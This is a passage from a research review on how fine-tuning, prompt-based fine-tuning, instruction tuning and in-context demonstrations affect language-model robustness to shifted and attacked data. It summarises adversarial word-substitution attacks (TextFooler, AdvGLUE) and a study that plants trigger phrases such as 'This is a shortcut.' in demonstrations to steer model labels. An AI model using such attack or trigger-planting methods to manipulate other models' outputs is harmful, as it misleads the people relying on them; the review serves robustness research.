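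All of these tests used images, but in principle the method also suits prompt-based fine-tuning of language models, which likewise starts from a model that can already attempt the task and adds no new layer.

### Choosing better training examples

Customers who fine-tune GPT-4o-mini or Gemini through an online service can only choose the training data, and cannot average weights or change the loss. Stacey and colleagues therefore replaced up to 500 training examples per label, keeping the total at 10,000.

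Their best way of selecting existing SNLI pairs was uncertainty sampling. They fine-tuned a model on random pairs, then ran it on 10,000 others and picked the ones where its probabilities were most evenly spread over the three labels. They also had the models write new pairs, including short, simple ones and ones with a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depended on several parts of it. They kept a generated pair only if the model gave it the same label all eight times.

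| GPT-4o-mini | Challenging tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 random SNLI pairs | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Some replaced with uncertain SNLI pairs | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Some replaced with short, simple generated pairs | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Some replaced with long, complex generated pairs | 60.9 | 82.2 |

Short generated pairs made up for the whole loss on the easier tests but did not help on the challenging ones. The long pairs helped on both, raising Gemini's average on the challenging tests by 2.8 points, about a quarter of the 11 points it had lost through fine-tuning. However, Command R, a third model, lost 1.2 points on the challenging tests when the long pairs were used.

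The benefit of uncertain pairs is smaller than it appears in the table. When the team repeated that comparison with 20 training runs instead of five, the gain on the challenging tests was a statistically significant 0.9 points, but about four fifths of it came from COPA-NLI. Pairs that the first model had misclassified were even harder but didn't improve the average, probably because so many had wrong labels. In a sample of 50 misclassified pairs, the team disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 24% for uncertain pairs and 4% for ordinary SNLI pairs.

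Training on MNLI, which covers several genres, had mixed results. On the three easier datasets shared by both experiments, GPT-4o-mini averaged 81.6% after MNLI training, about the same as with no fine-tuning (81.8%) and much better than after SNLI training (74.7%). But it averaged 56.8% on the challenging tests, even lower than after SNLI training. More varied training text evidently protects against only some shifts.

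Some of these losses may have little to do with shortcuts. Gemini's largest drop was on entailments that a text implies but doesn't state. Many of those might count as "neutral" under SNLI's conventions, so fine-tuning may have taught Gemini a stricter definition of entailment. The models also stopped writing out their reasoning after fine-tuning, and a better choice of SNLI pairs wouldn't restore that.

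### Fine-tuned models that hold up

Fine-tuned models can now do well on some popular tests of shifted data. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected combinations of training and test data from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion weights. For 14 combinations, at least one model scored above 90% in distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted data. T5-11B, for instance, scored 91.5% on MNLI and 90.2% on SNLI. RoBERTa-large trained on IMDb film reviews did better on Amazon reviews than on IMDb.

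Fine-tuned models can avoid even the overlap shortcut. After training on MNLI, DeBERTa-v3-base, with only 184 million weights, scored 98.5% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, where fine-tuned RoBERTa-large failed badly. DeBERTa had better pretraining and was trained on all of MNLI, including the few hundred exceptions to the shortcut, while RoBERTa had 1,536 examples. Mosbach and colleagues likewise found that larger models improved on HANS with more training examples.

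Other tests remain difficult. The table gives the best accuracy that any of the fine-tuned models reached, among those with at least 85% in distribution:

| Test | Best accuracy | Gap to in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 49.6 to 66.0 | 26.1 to 42.5 |
| PAWS | 50.9 | 42.2 |

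Taking the best model for each test makes the results look better than they should, for the same reason that choosing a checkpoint by its HANS score does. Gupta and colleagues also prompted Mistral-7B with a few demonstrations, but it scored below 70% on ordinary inference data and failed most of the inference challenge sets.

They also found that earlier studies had exaggerated the success of adversarial attacks on fine-tuned models. For three of five attack methods, rewording had changed the correct label of about 40% of the MNLI items, according to GPT-4. After the team excluded those items and the ones that a separate detector flagged as attacks, the success rate of one method against a GPT-2 model fell from 94.9% to 6%. The 6% figure is optimistic because the detector had been trained on that method, but many of the answers originally counted as errors were evidently correct for the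 reworded items.

These results are compatible with the idea that fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model. Gupta and colleagues did not test the models before fine-tuning, so a model that loses only 3 points between two tests might have lost fewer, or been more accurate on the second, with a gentler training method. Their results do suggest that the training data are a large part of the problem. When they trained T5-11B on WANLI, an inference dataset with more difficult examples, it held up on all three parts of HANS. However, its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, which makes a small gap easier to achieve.

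If fine-tuning harms robustness by displacing knowledge from pretraining, it should do little harm on a task for which pretraining gave the model no relevant knowledge. That would fit the results with artificial languages in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, where fine-tuning did about as well as prompting even on the more distant test languages.

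## Prompt-based fine-tuning and instruction tuning

If fine-tuning reduces robustness by changing what a model learned in pretraining, a method that needs smaller changes should reduce it less. Prompt-based fine-tuning is the obvious candidate because it keeps the model's own word predictions as its output. Utama and colleagues' RoBERTa models still learned the overlap rule, a shortcut, when fine-tuned this way, but the method may do less harm than adding a new classifier layer and training on the same examples.

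### Why a new layer can do more damage

A simple classifier turns the network's final vector $h$ into one score per label, $z = Wh$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training pushes $h$ in the direction

$$W^{T}(y - p),$$

where $p$ holds the predicted label probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The vector moves towards the row of $W$ for the right label and away from the other rows. In a new layer these rows start out random, so the first updates push the pretrained features in arbitrary directions. In prompt-based fine-tuning the rows belong to words such as "Yes" and "No", and the network already learned in pretraining to produce vectors that match them. If the prompted model already gives the right answer a high probability, $y - p$ is small and so is the update.

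Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, tested this explanation with attacks on RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned it on full training sets, including BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), AG News (news topics) and SST-2. In the prompted version, they averaged the scores from four prompt templates. Attack programs searched for synonyms or misspellings that changed each model's answer. Under TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, accuracy on BoolQ was 42.9% with prompts and 28.2% with a new classifier. On SST-2, it was 46.9% with prompts and 40.2% with a new classifier. Across four attacks and three datasets, prompts raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8 points and barely changed accuracy on unaltered text.

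The team then changed one component at a time:

| Accuracy under TextFooler | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Usual new classifier (two layers) | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| New classifier without its large random matrix | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Same, with the label layer fitted before fine-tuning | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Prompt-based, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Prompt-based, four templates | 42.9 | 51.4 |

RoBERTa's usual classifier puts a randomly initialized 768 × 768 weight matrix before the label layer. Removing this matrix helped as much as a single prompt on BoolQ and gave about two thirds of the single prompt's gain on AG News. Averaging over four templates added another 7 points on BoolQ and 3 on AG News. Much of the reported advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning therefore comes from having fewer randomly initialized weights and from averaging, neither of which strictly requires a prompt.

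Pretraining matters too, since the prompted version had no advantage when Raman and colleagues started from a RoBERTa network with no pretraining. The meaning of the label words hardly mattered. Using names such as "jack" and "john" as labels lowered performance by only about a point, far less than shuffling the label words did in Gao and colleagues' few-shot model. With a full training set, the model has enough examples to learn what an arbitrary word stands for.

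Some of the attacks probably changed the correct answer. On BoolQ, graduate students answered 85% of the original items correctly but only 74% of items that had fooled one of the models.

Raman and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested it on the other four. Across the 20 train-test pairs, prompt-based fine-tuning averaged 89.2% and fine-tuning with a new classifier averaged 86.7%, although the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other in distribution. Liu and colleagues had found that the advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning for sentiment faded at about 130 examples, but they used BERT-base, which may benefit less from prompts than RoBERTa does.

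### Two studies of attacked text that seem to disagree

In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) concluded that basic prompt-based fine-tuning is less robust to attacks than full fine-tuning. They tested ALBERT on six GLUE tasks and the corresponding parts of AdvGLUE, and measured the relative drop, which is the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model loses on the attacked items.

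| Method | Labelled examples | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layer | all | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% |
| New layer | 64 per label | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF: one prompt, with demonstrations | 64 per label | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% |
| PET: average of models trained with four prompts | 64 per label | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% |
| iPET: PET with unlabelled text added | two sets of 64 per label | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% |

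The results of Nookala and colleagues mostly agree with those of Raman and colleagues when both methods get the same amount of training data. Raman's team gave both methods the same data, but Nookala and colleagues base their main conclusion on comparing training on 64 examples per label with training on the full set. When both methods get 64 examples per label, LM-BFF and fine-tuning with a new layer are equally accurate on AdvGLUE. PET, which averages over four prompts as Raman's team did, is 6.3 points more accurate than fine-tuning with a new layer, close to the average gain of 8 points that Raman's team found.

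Like the raw drop, the relative drop can make a weak model look better than it is. The new layer with 64 examples has the smallest drop in the table but also the lowest accuracy on attacked text.

Two other differences between the studies could matter. AdvGLUE is a fixed set of items that fooled other models, whereas Raman's attacks searched for each model's weak points. The studies also used different pretrained models, and separate evidence, described below, suggests that ALBERT gains little from prompts.

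Nookala and colleagues attribute PET's better result to its use of several prompts. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate this cause, because LM-BFF also adds demonstrations to each input, which PET doesn't, and was trained for 1,000 steps rather than PET's 250. Nookala and colleagues also report that more training examples narrow the relative drop, but their figures support this only for SST-2, where LM-BFF's drop shrank from 39% with 16 examples per label to 33% with 256. On MNLI, the drop grew from 29% to 36%.

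### Topic, domain and language shifts in argumentation

*How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023) tests how prompt-based fine-tuning handles ordinary changes in the data, rather than attacks. It covers eleven tasks, such as judging which of two arguments is better or whether a text supports a claim. The test set for each task contains only new topics, new kinds of text or new languages. Scores are macro F1, which gives every label equal weight.

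Prompt-based fine-tuning raised the average score over all eleven tasks from 72.3 to 74.6 for DeBERTa-v3 and from 69.1 to 71.3 for RoBERTa, but lowered it slightly for BERT, from 66.8 to 66.4. The table shows some of the results for DeBERTa-v3. Label divergence measures how much the label frequencies differ between training and test data, and is zero when they match.

| Task | Shift | Label divergence | New layer | Prompt-based | New layer, in distribution |
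|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | topic | 0.1 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| Argument similarity | topic | 0.4 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 78.4 |
| Argument classification | topic | 1.6 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Product reviews | domain | 0.0 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Entailment | domain | 12.8 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 95.4 |
| Stance | domain | 70.8 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 63.3 |

In argument classification, the model decides whether a sentence argues for a position, against it or neither. Prompts added 10.6 points on new topics but only 3.7 in distribution, so they helped particularly with the shift to new topics. When Waldis and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors, the prompted version still grouped texts by topic in its last layers, while the version with a new layer had lost that grouping. This fits the idea that prompting preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining, though the plots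 don't show that the topic information caused the higher scores.

The random layer does not explain these gains well. Fitting the new layer before fine-tuning the rest of DeBERTa-v3 gave an average of 72.1, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, although the same step had helped considerably against Raman's word substitutions. A random layer may make a model easier to attack without much reducing its performance on new topics or domains.

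The benefit of prompts depended on the pretrained model. In the English tasks, BERT and ALBERT gained little or nothing from them. Both were also pretrained on the relation between sentences, while the models that gained more were pretrained only to predict or check individual words. This fits Mosbach and colleagues' results with OPT, which was also pretrained only to predict words.

For in-context learning, Waldis and colleagues retrieved the four training examples that shared the most distinctive words with each test item. On the seven English-only tasks, Orca-2 (13 billion parameters) averaged 66.2, GPT-3.5 averaged 64.9, and Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) averaged 60.4. Prompt-based fine-tuning of the far smaller DeBERTa-v3 reached 71.2. The large prompted models did better than the fine-tuned model on stance and entailment but worse under topic shift.

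The paper recommends in-context learning for domain shifts, but changes in label frequency may matter more than changes in domain. Product reviews also change domain, and fine-tuning worked well on them. Label frequencies change most in the stance and entailment tasks, and a model trained on thousands of examples can learn how common each label is. The recommendation also rests on only two tasks, and the team warns that GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the data, such as RTE, in pretraining.

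### Instruction tuning and reworded instructions

Instruction tuning is meant to let a model follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. The wording of the instructions can also differ between training and use.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students to write instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench, then compared how five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters performed with these instructions and with wordings from the models' training data. Overall accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new wordings in the paper's results table, although the figure in its text is more than five points on average. The drop varied a lot by task. It was below 1 point on MMLU for most models, but Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, lost 14 to 16 points on tasks with several classes.

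The variation in accuracy between instructions is arguably a bigger problem than the average drop. On BIG-bench questions, the accuracy of the 11-billion-weight Flan-T5 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across familiar wordings and 8.5 across new ones. The gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion weights, and a solved example in the prompt reduced it only slightly.

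Sun and colleagues also gave the largest Flan-T5 model familiar instructions for the wrong task. On average, it did better with these than with correct instructions in unfamiliar words. The wrong instructions required the same answer format as the correct ones, so the model may have inferred the task from the question and answer options, and used the instruction mainly to determine the format.

Further training can help or hurt, depending on the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased instructions lowered the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5's score on BIG-bench with newly worded instructions from 51.9% to 42.3%. A second method kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a few extra input vectors, with a penalty when two wordings of the same instruction led to different predictions. It raised the score from 51.9% to 53.7%.

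Later studies disagree on whether training makes models more or less sensitive to wording. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventional instruction tuning often made models more sensitive, and did so for Llama-3-8B on every training dataset. *RoParQ* (2025), which rewords benchmark questions instead of instructions, found that larger models were generally more consistent and that training on paraphrases made small models as consistent as much larger ones. Automatic paraphrases can be faulty, though. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that accuracy fell on reworded questions, but also that some rewordings added or dropped information.

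Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested how further training on a single task affects an instruction-tuned model. Choi trained Qwen3 models with one fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then had them rank passages under ten other wordings of that instruction. The table gives the standard deviation of ranking quality (scored from 0 to 1) across the ten wordings.

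| Qwen3 size | Before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller models much more consistent and improved their rankings. The 8-billion-parameter model was already consistent. Neither of its changes is statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the short and detailed training instructions is reliable. A third instruction, also more explicit than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

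These results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues, because a model trained on one task hardly needs the instruction. A model that judged relevance whatever the prompt asked for would have zero sensitivity. Low sensitivity is useful in a search engine, but it is not evidence that the model understands instructions better.

The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on how the model's answer is read. On a product-search task, Choi had the 8-billion-parameter model write its answer, and it seemed to become more sensitive after fine-tuning, with the standard deviation rising from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, the standard deviation fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. Over 99% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the difference.

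### Training with solved examples in the prompt

Instruction tuning mostly practises zero-shot prompting. Developers can also fine-tune a model with demonstrations in the prompt, in the hope that it learns the task and can still use new examples later. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied how the choice of those demonstrations affects the result. For a target input $x_*$ with answer $y_*$, this training maximises

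$$\log P_\theta(y_* \mid C, x_*),$$

where $C$ is a set of solved examples and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out $C$.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. Each language had a general test set and one from a specialised field such as medicine or law, giving 32 combinations of model and test set. The researchers trained with up to five demonstrations and tested with five. They then grouped the test sentences by how closely each one resembled its nearest demonstration.

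**Random demonstrations.** If the demonstrations have nothing to do with the target sentence, then once the model knows the task they say almost nothing more about the answer:

$$P(y_* \mid C, x_*) \approx P(y_* \mid x_*).$$

The model can reach a low loss while ignoring the examples in its prompt, so training does little to preserve its use of them. In almost all 32 combinations, its translations were about equally good whether or not the examples were similar to the test sentence. With very similar examples, it did worse than a model trained without any. To track how the model's use of examples changed, Malu and colleagues placed a paraphrase of the test sentence and its correct translation among unrelated examples. As training went on, the model's output resembled the supplied translation less and less.

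When the demonstrations are the training examples most similar to the input, their translations often share phrases with the right answer. Copying them lowers the loss, so training puts less pressure on the model to store the task in its weights. Since all the demonstrations are relevant, training also does little to teach the model to tell useful ones from useless ones. Models fine-tuned this way did well when a close match was available but were usually the weakest fine-tuned models when none was. One model, asked for a Tamil translation of a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report, repeated the translation of a demonstration about a fire in Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, which shared only the word "Iraq" with the input.

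The team measured copying by shuffling the translations among the demonstrations and checking whether the model's output matched a translation that no longer belonged to a similar sentence. Models trained on similar demonstrations copied more. But the shuffled prompts are highly artificial, and the team notes that the tendency may not always appear on real data, where retrieval often fails to find close matches.

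**Mixed demonstrations.** The proposed remedy varies how similar the demonstrations are to the target during training. Half of the prompts contain only random demonstrations, a quarter contain only the most similar ones, and a quarter contain one similar demonstration among random ones. In a tenth of the all-random and all-similar prompts, a paraphrase of the target with the correct answer replaces one demonstration. The model must then learn the task in its weights to handle prompts without a useful example, but it also benefits from finding a useful example when there is one. In translation, the mixture was among the best methods at every level of similarity. It also did well at writing database queries and at turning Spanish, German and French requests into structured commands.

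In ablation experiments, removing the similar training examples lowered accuracy at medium similarity, and removing the paraphrases lowered it at high similarity. Mixing similar and random examples within one prompt is harder to justify, because alternating between all-random and all-similar prompts worked as well as the full method minus paraphrases. Malu and colleagues suggest that retrieved examples already vary enough in similarity to provide the contrast that mixing is meant to create.

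The advantage at high similarity also calls for some caution, because one test condition supplied a paraphrase of the test input with its correct answer. Only the mixed method's training had included prompts like that, so the condition was close to in-distribution for this method. The tests include no classification tasks, so they don't show whether such training would help a model avoid relying on a shortcut like word overlap.

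## Demonstrations that differ from the test or contain a shortcut

In-context learning does not change a model's weights, so it avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to them. But the model still infers how to answer from the demonstrations, and these can mislead it even when nobody has tampered with the prompt. They may come from a different kind of text than the test items, or an irrelevant feature may happen to correlate with one of the labels.

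### Demonstrations from another domain

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, tested how much the domain of the demonstrations matters. They collected data for seven tasks, each with several domains, such as book reviews and appliance reviews. Every domain has its own training data and can serve as source or target. Large models received four demonstrations from one domain, then answered items from that domain and others. For comparison, the team fine-tuned smaller models on thousands of examples from one domain and picked the best one using more data from that domain.

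The table compares the best fine-tuned model for each task with GPT-4 on the same items from three domains. The target drop is again measured from the score with examples from the tested domain. Scores are F1 for the first four tasks and similarity to a reference text for the other three.

| Task | Fine-tuned, same → other domain | GPT-4, same → other domain | Worst target drop, fine-tuned | Worst target drop, GPT-4 |
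|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 → 91.7 | 95.2 → 94.7 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Inference | 91.0 → 89.0 | 87.0 → 86.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Sentiment about particular aspects | 74.4 → 47.2 | 51.0 → 47.9 | 32.4 | 6.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 → 83.5 | 71.0 → 71.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Writing questions | 77.7 → 77.5 | 76.0 → 75.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Summarisation | 63.2 → 62.0 | 64.1 → 64.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Writing titles | 65.1 → 63.2 | 58.0 → 57.9 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

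GPT-4's average drop never exceeds 3.1 points, while the fine-tuned model loses 27.2 on the task of finding the opinion about each aspect of a product. But GPT-4 scores higher than the fine-tuned model across domains on only three of the seven tasks, and on one of those by just 0.7 points. On question answering, GPT-4 has no drop but is still 12 points behind the fine-tuned model. Calderon and colleagues write that few-shot models "often" surpass fine-tuned ones across domains, which is a generous reading of these figures. As in other early comparisons, the prompted models were much larger than the fine-tuned ones.

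Some prompted models were quite sensitive to the source of their demonstrations. In the inference task, where the domains are MNLI genres such as fiction and government documents, Mistral-7B lost up to 10.3 points and GPT-3.5 up to 7.2 when the demonstrations came from a different genre than the test items, compared with 3.1 for the fine-tuned model. Each figure is the largest drop among six possible shifts, measured on at most 600 items per task, so chance probably accounts for part of it.

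The source drop would have made GPT-3.5 look much less robust. On aspect sentiment, its score was up to 37.0 points lower on a new domain than on the domain of its demonstrations. But demonstrations from the new domain would have raised its score by at most 2.4 points, so nearly all of that drop came from harder test items. Similarly, GPT-3 did equally well on MRQA with source or target demonstrations.

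### When adding demonstrations lowers accuracy

Calderon and colleagues found that more demonstrations usually improved scores both within and across domains, although the gap between the two sometimes grew slightly. In *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025) tested six families of open models with demonstrations that differed from the test items in domain or dialect, or with adversarial test items. Accuracy was significantly lower than with matching demonstrations and, unlike in Calderon and colleagues' study, fell further as they added more demonstrations.

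To fix this, they dropped the demonstrations and described the target data in the prompt instead. This zero-shot method performed as well as using demonstrations from the target domain. The user must know in advance what kind of text to expect, but a description is much easier to obtain than labelled examples.

An experiment with Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion weights, suggests why studies disagree about whether adding demonstrations helps. Its accuracy on HANS rose substantially with more demonstrations when they could come from any of the 30 sentence templates, but generally fell when the test item's own template was excluded.

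Part of the rise in the first case is a matter of probability. If all templates are equally common, the chance that at least one of $k$ random demonstrations shares the test item's template is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^k,$$

which is 29% for 10 demonstrations and 66% for 32. A demonstration from the same template differs from the test item only in its nouns and verbs, so the model may just need to copy its label.

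When the demonstrations came from other templates, most versions of the model did best with two. These mainly helped the model answer in the right format. They raised the combined probability of the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", from 70% to 100% and reduced a strong preference for one of them. Only the version with the most pretraining could make good use of more than two. All the demonstrations were still HANS items, so this was a milder shift than going from MNLI to HANS.

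The mix of labels also affected accuracy. With two demonstrations, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73% when both had the label "entailment", because this offset the model's bias toward the other answer. Adjusting the threshold between the two answers and adding demonstrations raised accuracy to 78.6%. Some of the improvement from demonstrations on HANS therefore has little to do with grammar.

### Correct demonstrations that mislead

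A correctly labelled demonstration can still do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 demonstrations from SST-2, the film-review dataset, after editing some of them to reverse their meaning. For example, they changed "can say" to "can't say" in a sentence that called a film wonderful, and changed its label from positive to negative. Every demonstration remained correct, and the test sentences were ordinary.

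When all 32 demonstrations were edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. The prompt explicitly instructed the models to judge sentiment, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the drop. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts, such as where the sun rises, caused only mild losses.

Qiu and colleagues think that the edited demonstrations make reversal so prominent that a model applies it to ordinary sentences too. A slightly different explanation is that the edits create a shortcut by pairing words like "wonderful" with the label "negative". The labels would then effectively be reversed for a model that gives sentiment words more weight than negation. The two explanations are hard to tell apart here because both predict reversed answers on ordinary sentences.

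Newer and larger models coped much better. The largest models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families were almost unaffected on SST-2, while the smaller ones in the same families still lost accuracy when most demonstrations were edited. A logic test gave similar results. There the team left the answers alone but added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled their premises:

| Hard logic problems | No demonstrations | 8 clean demonstrations | 8 altered demonstrations |
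|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with altered demonstrations than with none. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B still got most of the benefit of clean demonstrations from altered ones. Two of the newer models did slightly better with no demonstrations than with clean ones, so their users may be able to omit demonstrations, and avoid any shift in them, without losing performance.

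The order of the demonstrations had no consistent effect. With 28 of the 32 SST-2 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B did worst when the edited ones were closest to the test sentence (58.1%, against 72.9% for random positions). Qwen2.5-3B did best with that arrangement, at 98.9%. The paper attributes Llama-2-7B's result to smaller models being generally sensitive to recent text, but the figures for Qwen2.5-3B, which is even smaller, don't support this explanation.

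### Retrieving similar demonstrations

Many systems search a large collection for demonstrations that resemble each test item. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, work out when this should help if the collection, or source, differs from the target data. They distinguish covariate shift, where how common each input is differs between source and target, from posterior drift, where the same input tends to get a different label.

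For a task with labels 0 and 1, let $\eta_P(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label 1 in the source, and $\eta_Q(x)$ the same probability in the target. The reliability of the source for that input is

$$\frac{\eta_P(x) - \tfrac12}{\eta_Q(x) - \tfrac12},$$

with negative values set to zero. Suppose 90% of the target's annotators would call a review positive. If 70% of the source's annotators agree, the ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the source gives a weaker signal but the right one. If only 40% agree, the majority labels conflict and the ratio counts as zero.

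Zhu and colleagues then prove that any classifier $f$ satisfies

$$R_Q(f) - R_Q^* \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\big(R_P(f) - R_P^*\big).$$

- $R_Q(f)$ is the classifier's error rate on the target and $R_Q^*$ is the lowest error rate possible there. $R_P(f)$ and $R_P^*$ are the same quantities for the source.
- $\lambda$ limits the covariate shift. No kind of target input may be more than $\lambda$ times as common, or as rare, in the target as in the source.
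- $\kappa$ is the lowest reliability that still counts as acceptable.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of target inputs on which reliability may fall below $\kappa$.

With a large enough collection, the second term shrinks towards zero as the prompt gets more retrieved demonstrations. Covariate shift slows this but doesn't prevent it. The $\varepsilon$ term remains however many demonstrations there are. The paper also proves that no method restricted to source data can guarantee an excess error below $\varepsilon/2$, because the source contains no information about how the target's labels differ on those inputs.

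Randomly chosen demonstrations from the target have no such floor on the error, but only a few of them resemble any given test item, so the error falls more slowly. This comparison is less useful when there is no labelled target data, as is usually the case under a domain shift. The proof of the faster rate also treats the language model as a simple vote among the nearest demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on a sentiment dataset in which annotators disagreed on about 40% of labels. Qwen3.5-4B had to predict the ratings of each of 878 annotators separately. Retrieving demonstrations from the annotator's own past ratings worked much better than choosing them at random. When the collection also held the ratings of 100 other people, retrieval kept its advantage only up to 16 demonstrations. As the share of other people's ratings grew, retrieval eventually did worse than random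 choice. Using a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did not remove the problem, as one would expect, since even a more capable model cannot infer one person's taste from other people's ratings.

Retrieval could cause a related problem with MNLI and HANS. The correct label depends on the sentences, not the dataset, so the shift between the two is mostly covariate shift. But for a HANS item, a search based on shared words would retrieve MNLI pairs with complete word overlap, most of which are labeled "entailment". Retrieval could thus bring back the shortcut that a small random sample usually leaves out.

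### A shortcut planted in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested directly whether a model picks up a shortcut from its demonstrations. The procedure for sentiment was:

1. Choose one label, for instance "negative".
2. Add a neutral trigger to the end of every demonstration with that label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
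3. Add the same trigger to test items with the other label, in this case positive reviews.
4. Compare accuracy on these items with ordinary accuracy.

A model that judges the review should be unaffected, while a model that relies on the trigger will call the positive reviews negative. The prompts had four demonstrations, and the team averaged over the ten prompts that had done best on separate data. These are the results for OPT on SST-2:

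| OPT model size | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost, word | Points lost, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| 13 billion | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 |

Two controls support the explanation that the models used the shortcut, since large losses appeared only when the trigger was in both the prompt and the test items. When the trigger was only in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points with the word trigger and 3.6 with the sentence trigger. When the trigger was only in the test items, accuracy changed by less than 4 points on every dataset.

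Models picked up even a writing style, such as Shakespearean English, as a sign of the label. Choosing demonstrations that worked well on ordinary data did not protect against the shortcut, though using more demonstrations generally reduced the harm. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger that occurred in only one of them did more harm than one that occurred in four. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that models are remarkably good at spotting shortcuts, but it is odd that a shortcut would have more effect when fewer demonstrations support it.

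The models' behaviour is somewhat reasonable, because with four demonstrations, "reviews that end in this sentence are negative" fits the labels as well as "reviews that express dislike are negative". People prefer the second rule because they know what reviews are for, but a model has to get that preference from its pretraining or the wording of the prompt.

Tang and colleagues did not fine-tune the same OPT models on the same examples. Their results therefore show that prompting does not prevent models from using shortcuts, but not whether prompted models use them more or less than fine-tuned ones. Four training examples with a perfect shortcut could mislead a fine-tuned model just as badly.

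### Are larger models more susceptible?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts in the prompt. With the word trigger on SST-2, the 13-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 1.3-billion-parameter model (75.4% against 84.3%), so the finding there isn't merely a result of larger models starting with higher accuracy.

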